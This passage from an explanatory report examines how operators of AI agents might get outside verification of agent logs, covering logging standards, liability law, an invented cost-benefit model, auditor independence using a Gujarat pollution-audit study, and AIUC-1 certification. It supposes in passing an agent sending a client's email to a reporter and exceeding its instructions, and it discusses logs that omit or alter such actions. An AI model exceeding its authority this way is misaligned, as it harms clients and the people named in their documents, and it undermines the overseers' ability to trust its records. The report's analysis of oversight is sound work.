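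| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging by AI systems | Not yet settled |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, comes closest to asking for the evidence an auditor would need about an email. AIMS doesn't require a record of the recipient, so an operator could follow it exactly and still be unable to show an auditor where the email went.

Organisations are most likely to cite the standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), because they can be certified against it. One of its controls is to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the AI system is in use. A certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI, but it isn't evidence of what an agent did.

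A European standard for logging under the AI Act, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September 2026. Neither it nor ISO/IEC 24970 is likely to settle every claim an operator makes, because each operator writes its own policies.

Zhao proposes that standards should require each operator to name a second system, such as a mail gateway, to record each important type of action, and to compare its records with the agent log regularly. A client in dispute with the operator would still want records made by someone outside the company.

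### Liability and the outside record

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority.

Operators can still be held liable under ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. The case concerned a chatbot's advice and a small sum, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

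A firm might worry that an outside record would help someone sue it. But if the client sues over the email to the reporter, a court can usually order the firm to produce its own log, so refusing outside verification won't keep that log out of the case. An outside record, which the firm can't delete, does the most damage when the firm's log omits the email or someone has altered the log.

The same record could protect the firm. If a person used the agent's account to send the email, a trustworthy record of the sending program could show that the agent was not at fault. It could also limit the dispute to one email when the client suspects hundreds. But the firm has to decide whether to keep the record before it knows whether the record would help or hurt it, and a cautious lawyer may advise against creating evidence that the law doesn't require.

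### When verification pays

The firm pays for the verifier and for connecting its systems, while much of the benefit goes to its clients and to people named in their documents. An operator that considers only its own finances will use third-party verification when

C + E < S + rL

where

- C is the yearly cost of verification
- E is the expected yearly cost of having the outside record used against the operator
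- S is the extra yearly profit from customers who want verified agents
- r is the amount by which verification reduces the yearly chance of a serious incident
- L is the operator's own loss from such an incident.

The following figures are invented. The law firm would pay $60,000 a year for verification and expects the outside record to cost it another $10,000 a year in court. Verification would bring in $20,000 of extra profit. It would also cut the chance of a serious leak from 5 per cent a year to 3 per cent, and a leak would cost the firm $1 million.

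The left side comes to $70,000. The right side is $20,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $40,000, so the firm declines.

Suppose the same leak would also cost clients and others $4 million. Verification would then prevent expected losses of 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year, at a cost of $60,000. (This comparison leaves out S and E because they mostly move money from one party to another, as when a client switches firms or damages go to the person who sued.) Verification would leave everyone together $40,000 better off, but the firm $30,000 worse off.

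Different changes to the firm's position have quite different effects.

| Invented change | Firm's cost | Firm's benefit | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $40,000 | No |
| An insurer covers 80% of the firm's loss and passes on all its savings | $70,000 | $40,000 | No |
| The firm must pay half of other people's losses | $70,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| A client worth $50,000 a year in profit insists on verification | $70,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
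| Shared tools cut the cost of verification to $25,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

With 80 per cent of its loss insured, the firm would gain only $4,000 a year from fewer leaks, and the insurer would gain the other $16,000. If the insurer passed on all of that as a discount, the firm would gain $20,000, the same as it would without insurance. The insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount, because it doesn't pay for losses that the firm isn't liable for.

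Greater liability makes the firm take account of other people's losses, but it also increases the damages that an outside record could help someone win. In the table, the firm would no longer adopt if this second effect added $10,000 or more to E.

The hardest figure to estimate is r. An audit takes place after the agent has acted, so it can reduce only later incidents, and only if the firm fixes the faults the auditor finds or employees take more care because they expect an audit. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for agents. If r were zero, the firm would need more than $70,000 a year in extra profit from clients to justify the expense.

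Some companies may underestimate the benefits of better governance. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that 46 per cent of respondents to Grant Thornton's survey named governance or compliance barriers as a reason AI had underperformed or failed. Only 11 per cent thought risk and compliance was the function that most needed attention. The survey is weak evidence about verification, because Grant Thornton sells advice on governance and the question covered far more than outside checks.

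### Can the operator pay the verifier?

If the firm does hire a verifier, it will normally choose the verifier and pay the fee, so a verifier who reports an embarrassing email might not be hired again the next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

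Under the reform, auditors were assigned to plants at random instead of being chosen by them, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff checked some of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the reform, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

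Random assignment makes it very likely that the reform caused these changes. But the four parts were introduced together, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to agents. A verifier whom the operator chooses and pays can meet a professional definition of independence and still have a strong reason to be lenient. But the size of the effect may not carry over. The law required audits of Gujarat's plants, and a regulator could punish them, so many wanted a clean report as cheaply as possible. A firm that volunteers for verification to win over a sceptical client may prefer a strict verifier, provided the client can recognise one.

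In a SOC report, an outside accountant assures a company's customers that its controls over their data work. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* says promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about their credibility in the US. Journal of Accountancy's *February 2026* (2026) adds that accountants fear a loss of quality and objectivity. These warnings come from within the profession and don't show how often the reports are wrong.

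The new state laws solve only part of the problem. Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest, but the developer still hires the auditor. California bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, and from assigning anyone who had significant responsibility for the matter at the client within the past 12 months. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to please the plants because the plants paid them, even without a shared investment or a former job.

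An important client could copy part of the Gujarat reform by choosing the verifier and making the firm pay. An industry body could assign verifiers at random from a list. Agents' actions may also be easier to recheck than pollution, which changes between measurements. If the verifier keeps the signed grants and gateway entries, a second verifier can compare the same hashes months later and should get the same answer. The two verifiers may reasonably disagree about whether a summary revealed too much, so those judgements need closer review.

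### Procurement, insurance and certification

Buyers can ask for verification before any law requires it. Zhao suggests that they ask an agent's supplier to state its claims in a form that can be audited, name who writes each record, and let the buyer or its auditor obtain the records. If the supplier advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write.

Asking for evidence takes almost no effort, and in the invented example one valuable client was enough to change the firm's decision. But a supplier may find it cheaper to lose a small client than to install a new gateway, so procurement is most likely to work where a few large buyers, such as banks or governments, want the same evidence.

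Insurers have encouraged outside testing before. According to the Korea Times column, an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, and it tested electrical products when faulty ones were burning down buildings. Insurers had good reason to want those tests because they paid for the fire damage. An insurer that covers AI agents could refuse to insure firms that lack outside verification. That would be a stronger incentive than a discount, at least for firms that can't operate without insurance.

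The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is behind AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. Schellman, the first audit firm accredited to assess companies against the standard, reports that AIUC offers certification, auditing and insurance. AIUC therefore gains when more companies pass, but it also loses money as an insurer if certified agents cause harm. The risk of loss will be the stronger incentive only if AIUC bears a large share of the insured losses itself.

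AIUC-1 is more relevant here than ISO/IEC 42001 because it applies to agents. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), it covers data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. Like a test before release, the certificate gives a reason to expect good behaviour, but it can't replace records of what the agent did.

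Some companies have obtained AIUC-1 certification. Fieldguide, which sells AI tools to accounting firms, received its certificate in May 2026 after an assessment by Schellman. KPMG's US firm is the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have a certified AI capability. The supply of auditors is also growing, as Sensiba has received provisional accreditation. Sensiba expects companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to have a head start because some of the controls overlap, which would lower their cost of adopting AIUC-1.

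These announcements show that a market exists, but they don't give the number of certified companies or the share of operators that have applied. The early customers are also unusual. Fieldguide sells to accountants and KPMG employs them, so both have clients who care about outside assurance and may reward them for it. A company whose customers never ask about its agents would gain much less from the same certificate.
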